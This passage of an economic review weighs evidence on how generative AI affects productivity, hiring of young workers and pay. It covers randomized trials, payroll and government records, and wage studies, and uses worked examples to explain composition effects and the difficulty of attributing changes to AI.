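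Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less-educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who hadn't, but remained 0.20 behind more-educated people who had used it. Among people who relied heavily on the assistant, those who spent a long time on the task did far better on these questions than those who rushed, although their emails had been equally good. This comparison wasn't randomized, and careful people may do better anyway.

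The task took about ten minutes and needed no specialist knowledge, and the assistant came with the report already loaded. The trial therefore measures how much a general education helps with an office problem. An engineering degree adds knowledge that most people lack entirely, and the trial did not test whether AI can make up for that. About 13% of the group without AI seem to have used it anyway, so the effects may be somewhat larger than those in the table.

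In most trials within a single occupation, AI helped weaker or less experienced workers more. Cruces and colleagues report that in Dell'Acqua's trial, the weaker half of the consultants improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. At Microsoft, Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 39% for newer developers and by 13% for longer-serving ones, though the difference could be due to chance.

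Other studies found that stronger performers gained more. Nicholas Otis and co-authors gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp for five months and the others an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser had no clear effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, and those that had been doing badly did 8–10% worse. In a university debating competition, more able students gained more from AI. In Google's own evaluation of its coding tools, developers using them took 21% less time per task, and the more experienced ones benefited more. A non-randomized study of more than 160,000 developers also found that the gains went mostly to experienced people.

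The type of work probably explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. When the problem is already defined and AI can write a good answer, it gives weaker workers what they lack. A Kenyan shopkeeper had to decide what to ask and which advice suited the shop, and someone who judges this badly can do harm by putting more effort into following poor advice. Professional jobs include both kinds of work. AI could narrow the gap between a graduate and a senior engineer in writing a test script and widen it in choosing which board to build.

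Another possibility is that AI rewards a different skill from the ones employers screen for. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which participants comparable to early-career professionals taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Skill at getting useful answers out of the model and checking them predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving people diagrams of how the concepts fitted together reduced the spread in results.

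Agents produced yet another pattern at Microsoft, where the newest and the longest-serving engineers gained more than those in the middle. Murphy-Hill and colleagues caution that the newest engineers' gains may have come from settling into the job.

Trials also give AI to people who might not have chosen to use it. Imas notes that outside trials, AI use is concentrated among better-paid office workers, and managers use it nearly twice as often as front-line staff. AI could therefore help weaker workers more when they use it, yet still widen the overall gap between them and stronger workers.

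Working faster with AI can also mean learning less, which matters most to beginners. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2025) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some of them with AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for the others. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations did well on the test, and people who let the AI do the work did badly. Because the engineers were learning something new, this trial is a better guide to a first-year graduate's position than the follow-up by Cruces and colleagues, which came straight after the task and covered the same material.

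### What the trials leave out

Almost all of these trials measure speed, output or quality, and none shows what happens to a professional's pay. The Kenyan study comes closest because it measures shopkeepers' profit, which is a kind of income. In the Argentine trial, people competed for gift cards only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI. The average reward was therefore the same in every group, even though people with AI did much better work.

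Trials also keep clients, prices and the number of staff the same, so they measure how well a few hundred or a few thousand people do their existing jobs with a new tool. Firms change these things as AI spreads. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, examined 9.4 million American job advertisements and found that from late 2023 employers moved hiring away from work that AI could do and rewrote the tasks in the jobs they kept advertising.

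The tools also go out of date quickly. Microsoft's Copilot trial began in September 2022, but the paper reporting it is from 2025. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to cite its result three months later. In notes to a 2026 survey of technical workers, METR writes that most of the relevant experiments, apart from its own, date from 2024 or earlier.

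Better models probably speed up work more than the older trials found. How they change who benefits is harder to guess, because most of these trials gave people an AI assistant, and Ide and Talamàs's economic model predicts a different pattern of gains for AI that works alone.

### The same gain can raise or lower pay

Suppose a trial gives AI to our circuit-board engineer and she becomes 25% more productive. A design that used to take her 20 hours now takes 16. Each design sells for $1,600, so an hour of her work is worth $100 instead of $80. She is on a salary, so her pay doesn't change at once and her employer keeps the difference. She would get a raise if a rival firm noticed and made her an offer.

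Once every engineer has the same tool, more designs are for sale and their price drops. How far it drops depends on the elasticity of demand.

| Situation | Price of a design | Value of her hour |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $1,600 | $80 |
| Only she has AI | $1,600 | $100 |
| All engineers have AI, small fall in price | $1,400 | $87.50 |
| All engineers have AI, large fall in price | $1,100 | $68.75 |

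With AI, she is 25% more productive in all three cases. Her hour is worth more than before if the price stays above $1,280 ($1,600 divided by 1.25) and less if it falls below that. A trial can measure the productivity gain but not the price.

In the same example, a technician with less training used to finish one design every 40 hours and earned $40 an hour. AI doubles the technician's output to one design every 20 hours, which narrows the gap with the engineer, as many trials report. The technician then earns more than before as long as a design sells for more than $800. If the price settles at $1,000, the technician's hourly pay rises to $50 and the engineer's falls to $62.50, although AI has made both of them more productive. This assumes that customers accept either person's designs and that no rule reserves the work for engineers.

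## Payroll and administrative records: who is being hired

Payrolls and government registers record who has a job each month, so they can show whether a firm whose engineers work 25% faster takes on fewer graduates, which the trials cannot. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most influential study of this kind. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers, to look for those whom AI might affect first. The paper first came out in August 2025, and its August 2026 revision adds data up to June 2026.

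### Young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sort occupations into five groups by the 2023 potential exposure scores and compare employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
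| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

For every 100 exposed jobs that the youngest workers held at the start, there were later 89. If those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, there would have been 110, so 89 is 19% fewer. About half of that gap is lost jobs, and the other half is growth that only the less exposed jobs had.

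The loss barely changes total employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so an 11% fall in young workers' jobs in those groups removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors find no sign of economy-wide job losses.

Firms cut back by hiring fewer young people. Dismissals don't explain the gap in young workers' employment between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs, because the rate at which young workers left their employers fell at least as much in the exposed jobs. Base pay in the two groups diverged far less than employment did.

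The type of AI use matters too. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to separate automating from augmenting uses. In occupations one standard deviation higher in automating use, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25 and nearly the same among workers in their forties. Augmenting use had no clear effect on the younger group and was associated with about 2 points more growth among workers in their forties. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But these records date from 2025 and 2026, after hiring had already slowed, so some firms may have handed work to AI because they were short of juniors.

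Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from practice. To test this, they had a language model score how much each of 7,514 job titles relies on each kind. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on textbook knowledge, though this difference could be due to chance once they adjust for how many workers have degrees. Older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on knowledge gained from practice, and that result holds after the same adjustment.

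### From 16% to 19%

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025 version) is best known for its estimate of a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. The estimate compares more and less exposed workers within the same firm in the same month.

Suppose high interest rates make the electronics firm cut its young engineers and its young assembly workers by a fifth each. Engineers are more exposed to AI, but the firm adds nothing to the estimate because both groups shrink by the same proportion. A firm contributes only if it cuts engineers by more than assembly workers. The calculation therefore removes any effect that is the same across a whole firm.

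These within-firm estimates have since become less stable. Job titles were missing for about 30% of the sample, and for the 2026 revision Brynjolfsson and his coauthors filled many of the gaps and matched occupations to exposure scores more carefully. Under the original rules for including firms, the relative fall in the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11% in the first release to about 5%, which could be due to chance. The fall in the second most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%. Looser rules give falls of about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 11% in the second.

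The 2026 paper leads with the simpler 19% gap, which needs no such choices but doesn't remove shocks to particular firms. The increase from 16% to 19% is therefore partly due to a change of method. Measured the new way, the gap still widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the rate increases explain most of the pattern. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They found that job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. Almost half of the decline that the 2025 paper reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI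 began selling a version of ChatGPT designed for companies.

A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can look like a problem for the young alone. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, and all hiring stops for a year. Everyone gets a year older and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 to 300. The group aged 26 to 30 stays the same size, because 100 people turn 26 and 100 turn 31.

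Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. They also found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that need no degree, where new hires matter about equally in exposed and less exposed work. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes their estimate by a tenth of a percentage point. This test is weak because the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss the effect of high interest rates on offices.

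Unemployment claims support the critics on timing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used state records to estimate workers' monthly risk of claiming unemployment insurance in 22 broad occupational groups. The risk in exposed groups began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT came out. The separate effect they found after ChatGPT's release disappeared when they let the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate.

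People looking for their first job rarely qualify for unemployment insurance, so Frank and colleagues also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before ChatGPT's release. But the data leave out anyone who found no job within three years and any job that started after December 2024. These results make ChatGPT's release a poor starting date for any effect of AI, but they don't explain why the gap in payrolls kept growing until mid-2026.

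Another explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected. In the ADP records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. By November 2022, relative employment was back at its pre-pandemic level. The remaining 17 points or so of the fall came later, and a correction would have to overshoot for more than three years to account for them.

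A change in American tax law could also have slowed hiring. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct all their spending on research and software development in the same year, which made programmers more expensive to employ. The gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues drop all computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they drop technology firms. So the tax change can't explain the gap in other occupations, though it could have contributed to the fall among programmers.

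### Remote work and education

Remote work may be the most serious rival explanation, because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs AI can help with. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), which covers 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025, reports a rank correlation of 0.77 between how suitable jobs are for remote work and how much AI can help with them (1 would mean identical rankings). Beginners need more supervision than experienced staff and learn by watching colleagues, so remote work makes them less attractive to hire.

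Taken separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predict a drop of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors, when comparing occupations two standard deviations apart. When both are included, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect mostly disappears. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

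Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran almost the same calculation on ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result. When they included both factors, the AI effect grew and the remote-work effect vanished. They identified juniors by age, while the other team used online profiles and identified juniors by the seniority of their roles. Because the two factors are so closely related, small differences in the data can change which one appears to matter, so neither result is conclusive.

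The payroll result weakens most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education. The table shows the employment gap, in percentage points, between workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and those in the least exposed fifth, after they adjust for differences between occupations other than exposure. It uses firms that ADP has tracked since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap |
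|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The last figure could be due to chance. The adjustment for education may remove an effect unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's damage to students' learning. Or it may remove part of AI's real effect, if AI is best at what people learn in college. These possibilities are hard to separate in the data because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

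The evidence for people with degrees is therefore weaker than the 19% suggests. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have a degree, employment declined overall, but the gap between more and less exposed jobs was much smaller than in the main results. The gap was widest in jobs that few graduates do, where it extended to workers up to age 30.

### Government records

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, so the pattern might not hold elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the survey, small enough to be due to chance. The two sources agree in professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration,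 where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which explains some of the difference. Young people may also have found work at smaller firms that ADP doesn't cover.

In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used government records that link workers to employers. The records don't list occupations, so Tucker compared industries within states. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, and held steady in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out. The hiring rate had mostly recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer workers. Eight hires into a staff of 80 is the same rate as ten into 100.

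Tucker estimates that interest rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Some of the trends had also shifted around the start of the pandemic, possibly because of remote work or rising education levels. The government records therefore support the direction of the ADP result, but other causes may have contributed.

### Firms that adopt AI

All of these comparisons are based on what AI could do in an occupation, not on whether a given employer uses it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) looked for firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their operations. They found 10,433 among about 281,000 American firms. The 10,433 are large firms and account for about 16% of the jobs in the data.

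They used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If junior jobs grew by 2% at firms that adopted AI and by 11% at the others, the estimated effect would be a 9-percentage-point reduction in growth, even though adopters had added junior jobs overall. The method assumes that junior jobs would have grown at the same rate in both groups without AI.

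Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others over six quarters. Senior employment at adopters kept growing at its earlier, faster pace. Slower hiring caused the drop, and juniors at adopters became slightly less likely to leave. A stricter calculation, which compares juniors with seniors in the same firm, gives the same 9%.

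The decline in junior hiring started in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over, because it is easier not to hire someone than to lay them off later. They can't test this explanation directly. If employers expected too much of AI, hiring could recover. Their measure also misses firms that have no AI specialists but whose staff use AI, which probably makes the estimated decline too small. But firms chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been planning smaller teams anyway, which would make the estimate too large. Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study, which is less affected by this second problem, also found fewer junior hires.

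Firms can also keep a job title and change the work. Wang and colleagues found that American job advertisements shifted away from exposed tasks. Advertising fewer exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the shift, rewriting the tasks within the same kind of job for 39.5%, and the two changes together for the rest. For senior jobs, about 71% of the shift came from changing which jobs to advertise, while the mix for junior jobs was more even. A graduate engineer might still get a first job at the electronics firm but spend it on the test bench instead of running simulations. An exposure score fixed in 2023 would miss this change. But advertisements describe what employers ask for, and this study has no comparison group to separate AI from other causes.

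### Denmark

The strongest evidence against an early effect comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, lawyers and journalists. They then compared AI chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT's release.

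Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect on earnings, wages and recorded hours was close to zero, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. The result held for daily users, for people who reported large time savings, and in each of the 11 occupations. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks at work. Some moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but too few moved to affect the average.

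These results concern people who already had jobs. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at workplaces that didn't. Total employment and the mix of new hires didn't differ either. If chatbots had caused the decline directly, it should have been larger where employers promoted them.

One weakness is that the workplaces differed less than their labels suggest, since about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even where employers did nothing to promote them. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a much smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into a firm's operations, which may be why Hosseini and Lichtinger found a decline and Humlum and Vestergaard did not.

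### Totals for the whole economy

Monitoring in 2026 has found little change in overall employment. Mallett (2026), in *AI Boom Yet to Alter Labor Force or Wages, Says Report*, describes a European Central Bank study of American jobs between 2019 and 2025. All else being equal, jobs that AI could most easily replace grew about 15 percentage points less than jobs it could hardly replace. Yet the most replaceable jobs' share of employment fell only from 35% to 33%. The study starts before the pandemic, so its figures include the pandemic-era boom and the correction that followed.

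Other economists attribute young people's difficulties mainly to a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which companies keep their staff and rarely recruit. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, puts much of the weak market for young graduates down to a depressed hiring rate and finds no large losses from AI in high-tech industries. The economists Rodgers and Kassens attribute only about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. CIO Dive points out that they measured the skills employers ask for, which doesn't show whether firms are automating jobs.

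### How the findings fit together

Studies that compare firms can find different effects of AI and all be correct. Suppose two electronics firms each hire ten graduates a year, and only the first adopts AI.

| | Adopter hires | Other firm hires | Adopter's shortfall | Total hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | None | 20 |
| Only the adopter cuts back | 8 | 10 | 20% | 18 |
| The other firm hires the graduates it turned away | 8 | 12 | 33% | 20 |
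| Both firms cut back | 8 | 8 | None | 16 |

The gap in hiring between employers that adopted AI and those that didn't can be largest even when no graduate has lost out, and it can be zero when graduates have lost most. Hosseini and Lichtinger's 9% shortfall could therefore overstate or understate the loss to young people as a whole. Humlum and Vestergaard's finding of no shortfall would be compatible with a real loss if Danish employers that didn't promote chatbots also cut hiring, perhaps because they expected AI to improve. It would also be compatible with AI having no effect and something else reducing hiring everywhere.

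Comparisons between occupations can overstate job losses, because some of the young people who no longer get jobs exposed to AI take less exposed ones. This raises employment in the less exposed occupations and widens the gap. In the ADP data, the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations reached 19% for 22-to-25-year-olds, but the total number of people that age in work fell by only 1.9%.

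The two sets of records also cover different periods. In the ADP records, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths averaged about 13 points in 2024 and was more than 20 by mid-2026. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, before employers had today's agents, so a study of them could find little effect even if AI is reducing hiring now. American firms may also have reacted sooner than Danish ones, although Humlum and Vestergaard note that hiring and firing are about as easy in Denmark and that workers there adopted chatbots at similar rates.

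## Wage data: whether pay in exposed work has fallen

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay in American payroll records, and the Danish registers showed almost no effect of chatbots on earnings. Researchers who looked at wages directly in 2026 disagreed. Economists at the investment firm Apollo found that pay in the jobs where people use AI most had fallen behind pay in other jobs, but in some job advertisements, pay for exposed work rose faster.

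### Apollo's estimate

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses government wage figures for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measures exposure with Anthropic's records of Claude use and counts an occupation as highly exposed if people had used Claude for at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance. Eleven occupations qualified, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and financial analysts. Together they employ 5.8 million people, about 3.7% of American workers.

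The paper compares those eleven with the other 310, before and after 2023, using difference-in-differences:

log(real pay) = occupation's usual level + year's general level + β × (highly exposed, 2023 or later)

β came out at −0.067. Real pay in the highly exposed occupations was therefore about 6.7% lower in 2023–2025 than it would have been if it had kept pace with pay elsewhere. Press accounts often describe this as wage growth 6.7 points slower, which sounds like a loss that repeats every year. The equation measures one gap in the level of pay, averaged over three years. For someone on $70,000 it comes to about $4,700 a year.

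Edlich and Slok found no significant change in employment and concluded that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower pay instead of smaller workforces. Their employment estimate is too imprecise to support the claim that workforces haven't shrunk, because its range runs from a 21% loss of jobs to an 11% gain.

The pay gap was widest among low earners. The ranges below come from the published standard errors.

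| Occupations, by pay before 2023 | Gap in real pay | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid quarter | −10.7% | −16.8% to −4.6% |
| Second quarter | −5.7% | −14.2% to +2.8% |
| Third quarter | −4.0% | −8.5% to +0.4% |
| Highest-paid quarter | −2.8% | −8.3% to +2.6% |

Most engineers and scientists are in the top quarter of earners, where the result could be due to chance. But the confidence interval for that group also includes a loss larger than the 6.7% average, so the data don't show that high earners avoided a loss.

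### Eleven occupations

The 6.7% gap depends heavily on the cutoff Edlich and Slok chose for high exposure. When they counted occupations with a score of at least 0.4 as highly exposed, the gap shrank to 1.9%. At 0.6 it was 1.7% and could be due to chance. The main result is more than three times as large as either of these, although they write that it lies between them.

Seven occupations score 0.6 or more, and four more (database architects, financial analysts, software testers and statistical assistants) score between 0.5 and 0.6. If the seven lost 1.7% on average and all eleven lost 6.7%, those four must have lost about 15% on average. But according to the paper's appendix, their real pay fell by between 0.2% and 5.4% from 2022 to 2024.

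A bigger problem is that much of the 6.7% pay gap probably opened before 2023, in which case the method wrongly attributes an earlier trend to AI. According to the appendix, real pay across all eleven occupations fell by an average of 0.9% between 2022 and 2024, while the average for the full 321 rose by 0.4%, leaving a gap of 1.3 points after two years. If there had been no gap before ChatGPT, the eleven would have had to be about 18% behind by 2025 for the gap to average 6.7% over the three years. Such a sharp fall is very unlikely, especially because the government bases each year's figures on three years of survey responses, which smooths out sudden changes.

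Alternatively, the estimate may not measure what the paper describes. The paper reports a pay effect for blue-collar workers, but none of the eleven highly exposed occupations is blue-collar, so comparing highly exposed occupations with all others would have left nothing to estimate for that group. The calculation may have used the exposure score itself, which runs from 0 to 1. The 6.7% would then be the gap between a job where nobody uses Claude and one where people use it for everything. Computer programmers score 0.75 and the average occupation scores 0.17, so programmers' loss relative to that average would be about 3.9%.

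The paper's most striking estimate, a 24.3% loss among service workers, is weak on either reading. Only one of the eleven occupations, medical transcription, belongs to the official service group, and speech-recognition software was taking over that work long before ChatGPT. Edlich and Slok advise caution about the estimate, and it is not reliable evidence about the waiters and police officers they give as examples of service workers.

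For credentialed professionals, the appendix is more useful than the headline.

| Occupation | Observed exposure | Jobs, 2022–2024 | Real pay, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.57 | +16.9% | −0.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.35 | +3.3% | +0.4% |
| Computer research scientists | 0.34 | +13.9% | −9.0% |
| Software developers | 0.29 | +7.8% | +1.3% |
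| Chemists | 0.26 | −0.8% | −1.3% |
| Lawyers | 0.17 | +5.7% | +4.0% |
| Computer hardware engineers | 0.15 | +1.4% | +3.7% |
| Mechanical engineers | 0.08 | +3.3% | +1.7% |
| Biochemists and biophysicists | 0.08 | +6.2% | −6.2% |

Programmers' pay and employment both fell, which fits the repricing story. Biochemists' pay fell just as much, though they had almost no recorded use of Claude. Pay rose for computer hardware engineers, the closest match to the circuit-board engineer.

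The scores are also doubtful. Programmers score 0.75 and software developers 0.29, although many employers use the two titles interchangeably. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, point out that logs from one AI company also reflect who its customers are. When they changed only the platform that supplied the scores, an estimate of AI's effect on employment changed by a factor of 1.9. Scores from the consumer and business versions of one company's product produced estimates with opposite signs.

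### Other reasons for the gap

Several economists told CNBC they doubted that AI had caused the gap, according to *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute thinks AI could well push down pay in some jobs, but finds Apollo's sample too small to be convincing. He also describes how the gap could open without pay falling in exposed jobs. In his example, programmers and marketing staff both earn $100,000, and AI makes software cheaper to develop. The company spends the saving on marketing, and competition for marketing staff raises their pay to $104,000. Programmers still earn $100,000, but the calculation shows a loss of about 4%.

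Data centre construction could have a similar effect. Electricians and construction workers are in the low-exposure group and in high demand, as Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) notes. Hotels and restaurants raised pay for low-paid jobs quickly after the pandemic. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay rose 6.8% for hotel desk clerks and 5.1% for restaurant hosts. It rose more slowly for two of Apollo's eleven occupations, by 2.6% for customer service representatives and 3.2% for data entry keyers.

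Slok had made this kind of objection himself in an earlier Apollo note on employment, *Confusing AI with Fed Hikes*. He argued that people were blaming ChatGPT too much for declines in exposed industries, because higher interest rates, trade uncertainty and lower immigration had hit the same industries. Those shocks could also hold down pay, and the July paper doesn't adjust for them.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT told CNBC that he knew of no convincing evidence that AI had significantly changed pay in any industry or group. He expects much of the effect in the United States to eventually appear in pay, because workers there change jobs easily and have a weak safety net, which leads people who can't afford to be unemployed to accept lower pay.

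AI could also lower pay before it does any of the work. Axios suggests that executives' constant talk of replacing people may discourage staff from asking for raises or risking a move to another employer. The evidence for this is thin. Workers are quitting at about the rate of the mid-2010s, well below that of 2021 and 2022, but high interest rates and slow hiring would also keep people in their jobs.

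Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, whose records Apollo used, wrote in July 2026 that the American labour market had not yet suffered visible harm, and pointed to unemployment of 4.2% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*). Unemployment can stay low while relative pay falls, so the two findings are compatible.

### Advertised pay and the composition effect

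Job advertisements suggest that pay in exposed work is doing well. Svenja Gudell, chief economist of the job site Indeed, believes that exposed industries such as software development are adding jobs and could enjoy a "wage premium" (Burleigh, 2026, *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing*). InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?* reports that advertised pay in Indiana has risen faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones, even after inflation. However, the number of advertisements also fell more for exposed jobs than for unexposed ones.

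The drop in the number of advertisements could by itself explain the rise in advertised pay. Suppose a software company employs 40 juniors at $90,000 and 60 seniors at $160,000, and then halves the number of juniors. Its average salary rises from $132,000 to $142,500, even if no one's pay changes.

| | Juniors | Seniors | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 at $90,000 | 60 at $160,000 | $132,000 |
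| Half the juniors gone | 20 at $90,000 | 60 at $160,000 | $142,500 |
| The same, and everyone takes a 5% cut | 20 at $85,500 | 60 at $152,000 | $135,375 |

In the second row, average pay rises by 8% although nobody has had a raise. In the third row, everyone earns less than before, but the average is still up. It would take a 7.4% pay cut to bring the average back to $132,000, so the missing juniors could completely mask a loss as big as the one Apollo reports.

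The same thing happens in job advertisements. If the company advertises 40 junior and 60 senior posts this year, and 20 and 60 next year, its average advertised salary rises by 8%, but comparing each post with the same post a year earlier shows no change. Any claim that pay is rising faster in exposed jobs therefore needs an adjustment for seniority and job title, which may remove a large part of the rise. Even then, an employer can keep the title "junior engineer" but start asking for two years of experience, so pay appears to have risen for the same job when the job has changed.

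The composition effect can also lower average pay. Employment of medical scientists grew by 41% between 2022 and 2024 while their average real pay fell by 5.1%. Rapid hiring usually brings in younger people on starting salaries, so established scientists' pay may not have fallen. Across the US economy, technology and professional services have been cutting staff while restaurants, hotels and healthcare have been hiring, which lowers average pay even if pay for each job stays the same.

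Apollo's wage figures are also averages for whole occupations. Exposed occupations have been hiring fewer young, typically lower-paid workers, which probably makes their average pay look better than it otherwise would. The true loss for someone in a given job could therefore be larger than the averages indicate. This bias runs in the opposite direction to those described above, and nobody has measured the net effect on Apollo's estimate.

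Advertised pay has other limits as a measure of earnings. Many advertisements give a range or no salary at all. They cover only new hires and leave out bonuses, shares and whatever a candidate negotiates. Still, they reflect changes in the going rate sooner than surveys of whole occupations do. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that advertised pay across all jobs was growing more slowly than prices in the autumn of 2025. In March 2026 it was growing at 2.3% a year, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026).

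Comparisons of pay at a single point in time are also weak evidence. People in high-paid, highly educated jobs encounter AI more often at work, and *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) found that AI was a small positive predictor of wages. In a 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers that Lichtenberg describes, those who resisted AI tools earned $65,645 on average, while those who embraced them earned $81,526. Managers and other well-paid staff adopt AI sooner, so these gaps may have existed before anyone used it.

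### Starting pay

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides the strongest sign of falling pay, from a much wider comparison than Apollo's. It uses the same government wage survey but breaks each occupation down by industry and covers the whole range of exposure, not just a few of the most exposed jobs. It also uses job advertisements and career histories compiled by the company Revelio.

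In one study, jobs at the 90th percentile of exposure did worse on every measure of pay than jobs at the 10th.

| Measure | Relative change in pay |
|---|---|
| Average pay, government survey | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay | −8.7% |
| Starting pay | −10.8% |

They found no detectable change in employment. The order of the three results makes sense, because employers rarely cut the pay of people they already employ but can easily offer new recruits less. Suppose our electronics firm pays all 100 of its engineers $80 an hour, then cuts the starting rate by 10.8% to about $71.40 and replaces 20 engineers a year. Average pay falls by 2.2% after one year and by 4.3% after two. Anyone tracking only the average would notice the change late, and the engineers who stayed would see no change in their own pay.

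Workers in more exposed jobs also moved directly from one employer to another less often. That matters for pay because engineers often get raises through outside offers. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, likewise found larger falls in job-finding and job-switching among workers with high exposure to AI than among other groups. They also found that AI was associated with faster growth in wages and hours before large language models arrived, and that this advantage has since weakened markedly. A difference-in-differences calculation treats the old advantage as normal, so it can show a loss even while pay in exposed work keeps rising.

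It therefore seems plausible that pay in exposed work has fallen by a few per cent relative to other work, and newcomers have probably lost more than established staff. AI's role is less certain. Exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, and low-paid workers in person-to-person jobs made unusual gains after the pandemic, so relative pay in exposed work would have slipped even without AI. The 10.8% fall in starting pay is also hard to reconcile with the ADP payroll records, which show steady base pay for young workers, many of whom must have been recent hires.

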